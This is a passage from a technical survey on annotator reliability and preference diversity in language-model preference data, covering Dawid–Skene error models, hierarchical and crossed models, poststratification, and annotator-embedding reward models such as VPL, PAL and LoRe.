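2. Treat its predictions as the correct answers, and estimate each worker's confusion matrix from how often the worker agrees with them.
3. Use those matrices to compute the probability of each possible answer given the label.
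4. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. The method relies on the classifier learning the pattern in the correct labels without learning the mistakes. If it memorises its training set, it will reproduce every annotator's label, including the mistakes, and the original problem returns.

Each annotator must also label enough comparisons. In the linked layout from the first section, 300 annotators label 40 comparisons each. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would agree with a perfect annotator on about 32 of the 40, and with one who guesses at random on about 20. The standard deviation of each count is about three, so 40 labels are usually enough to tell these two annotators apart. They aren't enough to distinguish an annotator with 90% accuracy from one with 80%, because the expected agreements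 are about 30 and 27.

Khetan and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 100 simulated workers who were each either always right or always guessing. With one label per image, the method nearly matched a version that used the workers' true confusion matrices. Even when only about a fifth of workers were reliable, error for a fixed total number of labels was lowest when each image got one label, so that the labels covered as many images as possible. The same was true on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with a total of 1.2 million labels.

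They also used the real annotations behind MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday objects. With all nine labels per image, their classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.451, compared with 0.447 for standard EM and 0.433 for majority voting. With a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per image again worked best.

Their theory gives a condition for preferring single labels. For a two-class task with equally accurate workers and a fixed total number of labels, the bound on the classifier's excess error is proportional to

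√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average probability still assigned to the wrong answer after r labels. If workers are 90% accurate, this factor is 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three, so single labels are better. At 70% accuracy the factors are 6.25 and 4.67, so repetition is better. Khetan and colleagues put the threshold at 82.5%. If InstructGPT's contractors were all equally accurate, their agreement rate would put them just above it, at about 84%.

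This threshold comes from comparing upper bounds on error, and single labels did better at much lower accuracies in the experiments. The theory also assumes that the classifier can learn the task reasonably well and that there are enough labels to assess every worker. The recommendation to label more items depends on new items costing almost nothing. The aim is to predict correct answers, so the result doesn't show how best to estimate preference shares.

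### Reliability models for preference data

*Users as Annotators* adapts the approach to comparison mode, where different users almost never judge the same comparison. It replaces the classifier with a known difference in quality between two language models. One response comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and user j picks the stronger model's response with probability

1/2 + η_j (μ − 1/2)

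Here μ is the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users, and η_j is user j's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average, while a user who chooses at random picks it in 25. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and the developer discards labels from those who seem least attentive.

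The labels alone don't determine both a user's attentiveness and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. The proposed remedy is to estimate μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons.

The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. When a user paid attention, they chose whichever response a reward model scored higher. Dropping the least attentive 20% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering did not change the win rate. Because all attentive users had the same tastes, the experiment couldn't test how filtering affects people with unusual tastes.

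Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, also estimate reliability from single labels, but for classification tasks. They model each label as a mixture of the language model's prediction and a random guess, and learn each annotator's weight on the prediction during training. On three datasets with real annotators, this beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. They had selected the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference answers, so reliability varied unusually widely. With two possible labels, their formula has the same form as the one for attentiveness, and therefore the same ambiguity. If everyone chooses A 70% of the time, the data fit both a prediction of 70% with fully reliable annotators and a prediction of 100% with annotators who guess 60% of the time.

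Other researchers add reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the score difference by a competence parameter β_s for each worker:

P(A over B) = σ[β_s (r_A − r_B)]

A worker with β_s = 1 follows the ordinary formula, one with β_s = 0 chooses at random, and an "adversarial" worker with β_s = −1 tends to choose the lower-scoring item. On about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. Adding simulated spammers and adversaries widened the gap. Modelling competence therefore helps when many workers are unreliable, but adds little when the data has already been screened, as the face dataset had been.

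Researchers still use the Dawid–Skene model itself where repeated labels exist. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with "tie" as a third possible answer. Compared with simple aggregation, this raised the proportion of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. They then removed the inferred ties and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. The removed ties may include both responses of equal quality and responses that divide people sharply.

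Training on the resulting data usually improved benchmark scores. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for a Llama model but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% for a Qwen model. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity. Each reliability estimate for that dataset may therefore describe several people rather than one.

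Other current work on reward models also assumes that disagreement is annotator error. *CleanRM* (2026) treats each observed label as a possibly flipped copy of a latent true preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists subjectivity alongside fatigue as a cause of annotation errors.

### What happens to a coherent minority

Suppose ten annotators label many comparisons between a detailed response and a concise one. Seven always prefer the detailed response and three the concise one. The true split on every comparison is 70/30, and nobody makes a mistake.

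The Dawid–Skene algorithm starts by giving the detailed response a 70% chance of being correct. The first maximization step therefore estimates an accuracy of 0.7 for the seven annotators who chose it and 0.3 for the three who chose the concise response. In the expectation step, each of the seven votes for the detailed response multiplies its odds of being correct by 0.7/0.3. Each of the three votes for the concise response has the same effect, because annotators with an accuracy of 0.3 are usually wrong, so their votes count as evidence against the response they chose. The odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. In the next round, the minority's estimated accuracy falls almost to zero.

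The method for single labels has the same effect if the annotators each label separate comparisons of this kind. A classifier trained on the raw labels would predict 70% for the detailed response. Khetan and colleagues' method treats that prediction as a definite answer. Because the minority always contradicts this answer, the method counts their labels as votes for the detailed response in the second round, and the new classifier's prediction moves towards 100%. Ordinary log loss would have left the prediction at the true share of 70%, so here the correction for unreliable annotators removes information that the first classifier had.

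Real minorities usually disagree with the majority on only some comparisons. Suppose ten annotators agree on three quarters of the comparisons, and the same three disagree with the other seven on the rest. The algorithm then estimates the majority's accuracy at 100% and the minority's at 75%. A developer who keeps only the 70% of annotators with the highest estimated accuracy removes the entire minority, and the remaining data are unanimous.

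Repeated labels would expose the problem in this case. If the three annotators each made independent errors 25% of the time, any two would agree on 62.5% of comparisons, but they agree on every one. A developer can check whether supposedly unreliable annotators agree with one another more than the model predicts. If they do, they aren't just guessing, though they might share a misconception rather than a taste. With one label per comparison, the developer can't run this check directly.

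Huang and colleagues score an annotator's reliability as the average probability that the annotator reports the inferred answer, so someone with consistent minority tastes scores lower than someone who shares the majority's. They do this even though they write that their latent preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and describe it as a way to combine conflicting judgments into a coherent signal. *Users as Annotators* has a similar problem. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a careful user who prefers short ones may look inattentive.

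*The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects more broadly to majority voting, arguing that treating disagreement as noise silences minority perspectives on subjective questions such as toxicity. Weighting the votes doesn't answer this objection. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes "weak perspectivism", which may weight annotators unequally but still produces one label, from "strong perspectivism", which keeps the whole distribution of annotations.

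### When there is a correct answer

In some comparisons, though, the minority is wrong. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a response that names Canberra is better than one that names Sydney, even if 30% of annotators choose Sydney. The 70% share reflects what people know, and a developer has no reason to train a chatbot to reproduce it. The majority can be wrong too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. It also accepts that some tasks have no single correct preference, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long.

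Instruction-following is often similar. If the user asks for exactly three sentences, anyone can count them. Li (2026) shows in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that even unreliable judges can be useful when known answers exist. Li combined AI judges' verdicts on four benchmarks that have reference answers, using part of each benchmark to learn how much to trust each judge. On RewardBench 2, all 174 judges together had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Li also proves that, if judges err independently, one who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the first judge's votes can be reversed.

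This is the same reversal that erased the minority in the 70/30 example, but here the reference answers justify it. The labels alone can't justify it, because three people who believe the capital is Sydney could produce the same pattern of votes as three people who like concise answers. A developer who wants to use an error model therefore needs outside evidence about which comparisons have correct answers, like the biopsies in Raykar and colleagues' work.

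Many comparisons involve both fact and taste. One response may be slightly more accurate, while the other is easier for a beginner to follow. An annotator who chooses the second might have missed its error, or might have noticed it and cared more about clarity. A single reliability score for each annotator can't distinguish between these two cases.

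## Hierarchical models of comparisons and annotators

Hierarchical models draw each comparison's preference share from a distribution shared by all comparisons, without requiring any comparison to have a correct answer. When labels are linked to annotators, the models also draw each annotator's tastes from a shared distribution. The modeller estimates these distributions from the same labels. The estimate for any one comparison then falls between the share in its own labels and the average over all comparisons, and the fewer labels it has, the closer it stays to the average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, as opposed to full pooling, which gives every comparison the same share, or no pooling, which gives a comparison with one label a share of either 0% or 100%.

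### What one label does to an estimate

The simplest version describes how shares vary across comparisons with a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the shares cluster more tightly around that mean as a + b grows. If k of n annotators choose A, the estimated share is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The distribution therefore acts like a + b extra labels, a of them for A. With a Beta(2, 2) distribution, one label for A moves the estimate from 50% to (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 60%.

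The modeller is supposed to learn a and b from the data, and single labels don't allow that. The probability that a comparison's only label is A is the average share, a/(a + b). If K of N comparisons receive the label A, the likelihood is

[a/(a + b)]^K × [b/(a + b)]^(N − K)

which depends on a and b only through a/(a + b). Suppose 6,000 of 12,000 single labels go to A. The three distributions below all give those labels exactly the same probability.

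| Distribution of shares | What it says about the population | Estimated share after one label for A |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | On about three quarters of comparisons, at least 95% of people agree | 0.92 |
| Beta(2, 2) | About 80% of shares lie between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Beta(50, 50) | About 95% of shares lie between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.505 |

The last column is also the probability that a second annotator would agree with the first, so a second label on each comparison would quickly distinguish these cases, while adding more comparisons with one label each never would. The sum a + b controls how strongly estimates shrink towards the average, and here it is determined entirely by the prior.

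Changing the shape of the distribution doesn't let single labels determine its spread. A tutorial from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, fits repeated yes-or-no trials with both a beta distribution and a normal distribution on the log odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. If each comparison has one label and 70% of labels go to A, the log odds in the normal version could have a mean of 0.85 and no spread, or a mean of about 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2.

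Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007) write in *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses* that extra variation in single yes-or-no responses is well known to be impossible to model, but that researchers often include a parameter for it anyway. Software will usually return a number for such a parameter, but if the prior treats the mean and the strength of shrinkage as independent, the estimate of the strength only reproduces the prior.

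### Adding features and annotators

A richer model also uses what the responses are like and who chose between them. Each label belongs to one comparison and one annotator, so the model is *crossed*:

P(annotator j chooses A in comparison i) = Φ[x_i · (w + v_j) + u_i]

- x_i holds the differences between A's and B's features, such as length or warmth.
- w holds the average weight that annotators put on each feature.
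- v_j is annotator j's departure from the average, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σ.
- u_i is anything else about comparison i that moves all annotators the same way, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ_u².

The vector w + v_j is annotator j's preference type, so w and Σ together describe the type distribution.

In the linked layout from the first section, 300 annotators each label 40 different comparisons. Suppose the only feature is which response is longer. If every annotator has a 60% chance of picking the longer response, the number of times each one does so has a standard deviation of about 3.1. If half of them have an 80% chance and the other half a 40% chance, the average is still 24 out of 40, but the standard deviation rises to about 8.5. With 300 annotators, these two cases are easy to distinguish, so the spread of annotators' weights can be estimated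 even though no two annotators label the same comparison.

The comparison effect u_i is different, because it influences only one label. Averaging over it gives

P(A) = Φ[x_i · (w + v_j) / √(1 + σ_u²)]

Raising σ_u from 0 to 1 and multiplying all the weights by √2 leaves every probability unchanged, including the joint probability of one person's 40 answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that all annotators have the same weights and that the features of some group of comparisons imply a 69% share. With no comparison effects (σ_u = 0), each of those comparisons has a share of 69%. With σ_u = 1, the average is still 69%, but about two thirds of the shares lie between 38% and 96%, and the rest fall outside that range. This is the grouping loss described in the section on pooling, represented here by σ_u, which the labels can't determine.

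| Source of variation | Estimable from linked single labels? |
|---|---|
| Average weight on a feature | Yes, relative to the unexplained variation |
| Differences between annotators' weights | Yes, relative to the unexplained variation |
| Comparison effects that the features miss | No |
| One person's particular reaction to one comparison | No |

(A model with a logistic curve in place of Φ can technically extract a value for σ_u² from slight differences in the curve's shape. That value is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the curve is exactly logistic.)

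Separating the last row from response noise would require the same annotator to judge the same comparison more than once. *Rating the Raters* (2026) includes an interaction between rater and item, but its items are rating-scale questions, such as whether a text is hate speech, that a rater can answer about many texts. Comparisons in a preference dataset don't share a recurring element like this unless the modeller finds one among their features.

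The 300-person example also depends on each annotator receiving a random selection of comparisons. But *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) points out that each conversation in PRISM belongs to one participant. Someone whose conversations are all about abortion might seem to have unusual tastes when the topic would have shifted anyone's choices in the same direction.

### The same model in economics

Economists have long used a close relative of this model, *mixed logit*, to study choices such as how people travel to work. It averages the logistic formula over a distribution f of weights:

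P(A over B) = average of σ(x · θ), with θ drawn from f

If each person keeps the same θ for all their choices, this is the crossed model with a logistic curve and no comparison effects. Market researchers estimate it by *hierarchical Bayes*. They ask each respondent to choose between products repeatedly, put priors on the mean and covariance of θ, and estimate each respondent's weights, shrunk towards the average.

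As *MixDPO* recounts, McFadden and Train showed in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, under mild conditions. Random utility models assume that people choose the option with the highest utility and that utilities vary randomly. The theorem shows that mixed logit is flexible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular set of choices will distinguish one distribution f from another.

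*MixDPO* applies mixed logit to direct preference optimization. The sensitivity β, which multiplies the difference in reward between two responses, is normally a fixed number. *MixDPO* treats it as a random draw from a log-normal or gamma distribution and learns that distribution's parameters during training. This improved the aggregate alignment score by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model. On PRISM, it also increased the average margin by which the model favoured the response that annotators in each subgroup had chosen.

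Because β is always positive, the model lets people differ in how sharply they distinguish two responses but not in which one they are more likely to choose. It also draws β anew for each decision, so it doesn't use the fact that 19 labels came from one person. A single comparison also isn't enough to infer the spread of β. If the reward difference is 1 and β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, A's share is 79%, the same as if β were fixed at 1.3. The win rates and margins don't test the predictions against measured shares.

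### Crossed models on real judgments

When many people judge the same items, researchers can estimate rater and item effects separately. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Between 60 and 104 raters, from a pool of 252 in the United States and India, rated each conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure. Rater and conversation effects alone accounted for about 59% of the variation on the statistical model's underlying scale.

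They also let each rater react differently to a conversation's severity, which corresponds to the annotator-specific weights above. This raised the model's expected log score on new data by 39 points, while letting race interact with gender, age, education and severity raised it by only six. Differences in raters' sensitivity to severity evidently mattered a good deal beyond what the demographic categories captured.

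*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) applies a crossed model to preferences. Seven students of English and psychology each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair was by a model trained to reason at length. The researchers fitted 18 logistic models, covering three match-ups between language models and six questions about the stories. Variance between annotators exceeded variance between pairs in 12 of them, and the median variances were 0.38 and 0.28, respectively. An annotator one standard deviation above average would turn an even contest into about 65–35. One annotator preferred the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs and another in 80%.

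Those differences greatly reduce how much the data can support. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 60% of 140 judgments against its predecessor GPT-4o. If those were 140 independent labels, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would be the clear winner. The crossed model gives 43% to 78%, because the labels come from only seven people and 20 pairs. Seven people are also too few to estimate precisely how much readers in general differ. Nobody judged a pair twice, so the study can't separate response noise from a reader's specific reaction to a pair.

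Most preference data are much sparser. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds annotator-specific parameters to a Bradley–Terry model of clinicians' judgments in mental healthcare to reduce overfitting on each question.

### Partial pooling for each annotator

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, works with PRISM's ratings from 0 to 100, where linked data make the strength of shrinkage estimable. Raj first trains an ordinary reward model on everyone's preferences. Each rater j then gets a line that converts the model's reward into that person's rating,

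rating = α_j × reward + β_j

and each slope α_j moves towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own slope is

τ² / (τ² + V_j)

where τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters and V_j is the sampling variance of rater j's own estimate. For the raters with the fewest ratings, V_j is about four times τ², so their own slope counts for only a fifth of the estimate. The offsets β_j get the same treatment. With several numerical ratings per person, the scatter around each line supplies V_j, and whatever spread remains between the lines supplies τ². A lone binary label offers neither.

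Across 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one shared line, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling, which is 8.6% below the shared line's error. Partial pooling beat the shared line once a rater had given five ratings, while separate lines needed 20 to match it. Partial pooling made predictions worse for about 28% of raters, and Raj warns that shrinkage does the most harm when people with few ratings hold rare views.

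The gain is smaller than it looks for recovering how a population divides. Adjusting only the offsets gave a 7.5% improvement, but an offset cancels when the same person compares two responses. A positive slope doesn't change which response scores higher either, so accuracy at predicting choices was 68.34% with or without the adjustment. The method learns how people use a rating scale, and it predicts that practically everyone prefers the response with the higher reward. Models that give annotators different reward functions, such as the one in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), can represent people with opposite preferences.

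### From annotators to a stated population

Even a perfect model of the annotators describes only the annotators. Political scientists face a similar gap when they use a national survey to estimate opinion in one state, and their usual remedy is *multilevel regression with poststratification*. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026), which credits the method to Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), breaks it into three parts: a regression of the answer on demographic traits, partial pooling across sparse categories, and a weighted average that uses census counts. For preference data, the last step is

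population share = sum over groups c of π_c × p_c

where π_c is group c's fraction of the population and p_c is the model's estimate of the share of that group who prefer A.

Suppose 50 annotators label a comparison, or close neighbours that the model treats alike.

| Group | Fraction of annotators | Fraction of population | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 50% | 28 of 40 |
| 40 and over | 20% | 50% | 4 of 10 |

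The annotators' overall share is 32/50 = 0.64. Weighting the groups by population gives 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55, but the older group's 0.40 is based on ten labels. If partial pooling adds the equivalent of ten labels at the overall share of 0.64 to each group, the estimates become 0.69 and 0.52, and the population share becomes 0.60. Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance variation among ten people, but it also pulls the smaller group's estimate towards the larger group's.

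*Bounding MrP* (2026) stresses that with several traits, the modeller needs to know how common each combination is. For example, the weights depend on how many over-40s have degrees, so knowing how many people are over 40 and how many have degrees isn't enough. For language models, some of the traits that matter most may not be recorded in any census, such as how often someone uses a chatbot.

The largest application to language models is HUMAINE, a project by the recruitment platform Prolific. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and pick a winner or declare a tie. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Their Bradley–Terry model gives each of 28 language models a general skill plus partially pooled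 adjustments for each age, ethnic and political group. They then average the adjustments using census weights.

Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall.

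These results concern models rather than individual comparisons. Each participant chose the topic, so the estimates describe which model would win across the conversations people choose to have, and some of the age gap may come from older and younger people raising different subjects. The equations contain no term for the individual participant, so they can't separate lasting differences within an age group from response noise. They also add up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics without interactions. This removes the need for census figures on every combination of these traits, but Homan and colleagues found such interactions, with East Asian women less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe and South Asian women more likely.

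Averaging skills also gives a slightly different result from averaging shares. If A leads B by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale in one half of the population and by 0 in the other, the average lead of 1 implies a share of 73% for A, while the true share is 69%.

A developer can also apply population weights before training. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. If two thirds of the annotators are type A and one third are type B, but the population is split evenly, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Each type B label should therefore count twice as much as a type A label, so Eckman and colleagues duplicate the type B labels.

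They tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, making type B more likely than type A to call a tweet offensive. The more the two types disagreed, the further the probabilities from classifiers trained on unbalanced annotators were from the population's. Duplication reduced this error to about the level of a representative pool. Accuracy at predicting the yes-or-no label also fell as the types disagreed more, but by about as much with balanced annotators as with unbalanced ones, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the effect of the imbalance. For hate speech, which was rarer, duplication helped only on the most contested tweets.

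Each tweet had at least nine labels, but the weights also work with only one label per comparison. If annotators receive comparisons at random, weighting each label in the log loss changes the best prediction from the share of annotators who prefer an option to the share of the population who prefer it.

### People who never annotate

All these adjustments assume that, within each group, people who annotate have the same preferences as people who don't. In HUMAINE, for example, the census weight for over-55s multiplies the answers of those who signed up to Prolific. They may be more comfortable with technology, or more patient with long text, than others their age.

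If the assumption fails, weighting can make an estimate worse. In the 50-annotator example, suppose that annotators are a tiny part of the population and that 60% of older people who would never annotate prefer A, compared with 40% of the older annotators. The true share is then 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65. The unweighted estimate of 0.64 is off by one point, while the weighted estimate of 0.55 is off by ten. More labels from the same kind of annotators would reduce the variance of the weighted estimate but not its bias.

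*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to estimate each group's probability of joining the sample and include it as a predictor in the regression. This relies on recorded traits to explain who joins. Raj's results give some reason to doubt how much such traits explain. Of six traits tested in PRISM, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably linked to how people used the rating scale, and it explained under 2% of the variation in their offsets. Preferences between responses may depend more on demographics than rating habits do, but a developer would have to check this.

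Representativeness also involves more than demographics. Jha compared MultiPref's two experts with its two ordinary crowdworkers on the 2,885 comparisons where each pair agreed internally, and found that the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Chance alone would produce a rate of about 9% if the two groups had identical tastes and 82% of all annotators favored the same response in each comparison, leaving ties aside. A crossed model with a term for expertise could test whether the groups really differ. If they do, the developer can't take the weights from the census, because the right balance between experts and everyone else depends on whose preferences the developer wants the model to follow.

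## Annotator embeddings and latent preference types

The crossed model in the last section needs features that someone has chosen in advance, such as length or warmth. Embedding models learn the features from the labels as well. A shared network turns each response into a list of numbers φ, and annotator j has a vector w_j that puts a weight on each number:

P(annotator j chooses A) = σ[w_j · (φ_A − φ_B)]

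The vector w_j is the annotator's *embedding*, an estimate of that person's preference type. A developer can predict the preference share of a comparison by averaging this probability over all annotators.

Each label trains both the annotator's vector w_j and the network that computes the features φ. The label y is 1 if annotator j chose A and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of A. Training moves w_j in proportion to (y − p)(φ_A − φ_B), towards the features of the chosen response, which affects only annotator j's predictions. It also pushes the network to change φ_A − φ_B in proportion to (y − p)w_j, which affects the predictions for every annotator.

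Annotator embeddings let a model combine information from comparisons that only one person saw. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 40 comparisons on assorted topics, with none in common. Ana usually picks the shorter answer and Ben the longer one. The easiest way to fit both sets of labels is to learn a feature for length and give it opposite weights in their two embeddings. The model can then predict that Ben would have picked the longer answer in Ana's comparisons. Without annotator identifiers, their opposite preferences for length would offset each other.

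### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a person's vector from a handful of answers instead of storing one for each annotator. Their method, VPL, works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each of the person's labelled comparisons into numbers.
2. An encoder network combines these into a normal distribution over a hidden vector z, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate.
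3. The reward model scores a new response using its text and a random draw of z.
4. Training minimises the log loss on the person's other labels, plus the KL divergence between the person's distribution and a standard normal.

The KL term pulls every annotator's vector towards the same centre, so a vector moves away from it only if that improves the predictions enough. The model needs no further training to handle a new annotator, because the encoder can compute a vector directly from their answers.

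All the language experiments used simulated users. In one experiment with two types of user, one type always chose the more helpful response and the other always chose the more honest one, according to scores from the UltraFeedback dataset. Given two to eight answers per user, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons on which all the types agreed, so a single model could do little better than chance with two types. The encoder infers every user's preferences from their answers, so there are no separate figures for known and new users.

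Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can collapse when data are sparse. The encoder gives every user nearly the same distribution, the reward model's output stops depending on it, and VPL becomes a single reward model with unused parts. On simulated UltraFeedback users, the types merged into one cluster, whereas Poddar and colleagues had plotted separate clusters.

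Kim and Kim check for collapse without new labels by reversing all of a person's choices and running the encoder again. In a working encoder, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed one neither changed. They then train the encoder to flip the mean and keep the variance when choices are reversed, which reduces collapse. After this training, though, passing the check is weak evidence that the vectors capture real differences between people.

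### PAL and its prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, place annotators and responses on a shared map. Each person has an *ideal point* and tends to prefer whichever response lies closer to it. Finding an unrestricted point in a space with many dimensions would take many labels, so PAL makes each ideal point a weighted average of K shared prototypes:

a_j = w_j1 p_1 + … + w_jK p_K

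Each person's weights are never negative and add up to 1. In another version, the prototypes are functions of the prompt, so a person's ideal can change with it. Training starts from random values and updates the map, the prototypes and everyone's weights together. For a new annotator, the developer freezes the map and the prototypes and fits only the K weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a linear version with enough annotators, the number of labels needed per person grows with K rather than the number of dimensions.

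PAL's main language test used posts and summaries from OpenAI's summarization data (TL;DR), but the preferences were constructed. A majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. PAL's accuracy was 92.8% for known annotators and 91.6% for new ones with ten labels each. A single model trained by direct preference optimization reached 58.9% and 55.4%, respectively.

The results from real people are less clear. In Pick-a-Pic, users choose between two generated images. On test images that didn't overlap with the training data, PAL scored 70.0%, against 68.0% for PickScore, a leading single model. But PAL can beat earlier models even with K = 1, which gives everyone the same ideal, so personalization can't explain all the gain. Chen and colleagues suspect strict instructions and heavy reliance on a few contributors have made many existing datasets homogeneous.

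Prototypes also limit who the model can represent. If one prototype favours answers of 100 words and the other favours 400, the closest match for someone who wants 20 words is the 100-word prototype.

### Low-rank reward models

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula at the start of this section directly. Each entry of φ is a *basis reward function*, and a person's reward is a weighted average of them. The idea comes from recommender systems, which approximate a huge table of users and items as the product of two much smaller ones. Nobody can list every possible response as an item, so a network computes the basis scores from the text. LoRe trains the basis and the known annotators' weights together, then freezes the basis and fits each new person's weights to a few labels.

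They report results for both simulated and real annotators:

| Annotators | Labels per known / new person | Single model, known / new | LoRe, known / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated (PersonalLLM) | 45 / 9 | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| 40 real (TL;DR) | 100 / 50 | 60.0% / 60.0% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| 40 real (TL;DR) | 150 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| 1,286 real (PRISM) | about 4 / 4 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

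LoRe's advantage for new people is surprisingly large on PRISM, at ten points with about four labels per person, compared with only two to six points on TL;DR with 50. Scoring each new person with someone else's weights could test whether the four labels are responsible. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would have come from a better model of the average person.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow weights of either sign and penalise large ones. They disagree with Bose and colleagues about the data this requires. Their training starts by decomposing a matrix with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison. With one label per comparison, no two rows have entries in the same column, so the rows are orthogonal and the decomposition returns the individual annotators instead of a shared pattern. Shenfeld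 and colleagues call learning without overlap ill-posed, and they used language models to add judgments to PRISM until each prompt had 50.

Bose and colleagues trained on PRISM without adding overlap between annotators. Connecting annotators through the table of their choices alone requires overlap, but the text of the comparisons can also connect them, provided that similar features mean the same thing across comparisons. Pooling relies on this assumption for average preferences, and here it must also hold for each person's tastes.

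Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. They used 15 comparisons to estimate each person's weights, and in another 15 the volunteer chose between a personalized response and GPT-4o's default response. The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. Some of that preference could reflect changes that almost everyone likes. Showing volunteers responses tailored to somebody else would have separated the effect of such changes from the effect of personalization.

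### The same methods on the same data

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retrained these methods on the same small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B. Their results for PRISM's real annotators are very different from the earlier ones.

| Model | Bose and colleagues, known / new | Lee and colleagues, known / new |
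|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64.0% / 61.0% | 60.0% / 60.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% / 58.2% | 59.6% / 58.8% |
| PAL | 70.8% / 59.0% | 60.8% / 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% / 71.0% | 60.4% / 59.7% |
| VRF (new in 2026) | – | 62.1% / 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point lead for new annotators in Bose and colleagues' experiments became a half-point deficit in Lee and colleagues'. Bose and colleagues trained a linear layer on a strong existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all of a much smaller model. Still, an advantage that depends this much on the set-up is poor evidence about how much people differ.

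Lee and colleagues' own method, VRF, combines VPL's distributions with LoRe's basis functions. It describes each person by a normal distribution, and gives more weight to basis functions whose own distributions lie nearby. Write μ and s² for the weighted mean and variance of the basis functions' score differences. The predicted probability is

P(A over B) = σ[μ / √(1 + πs²/8)]

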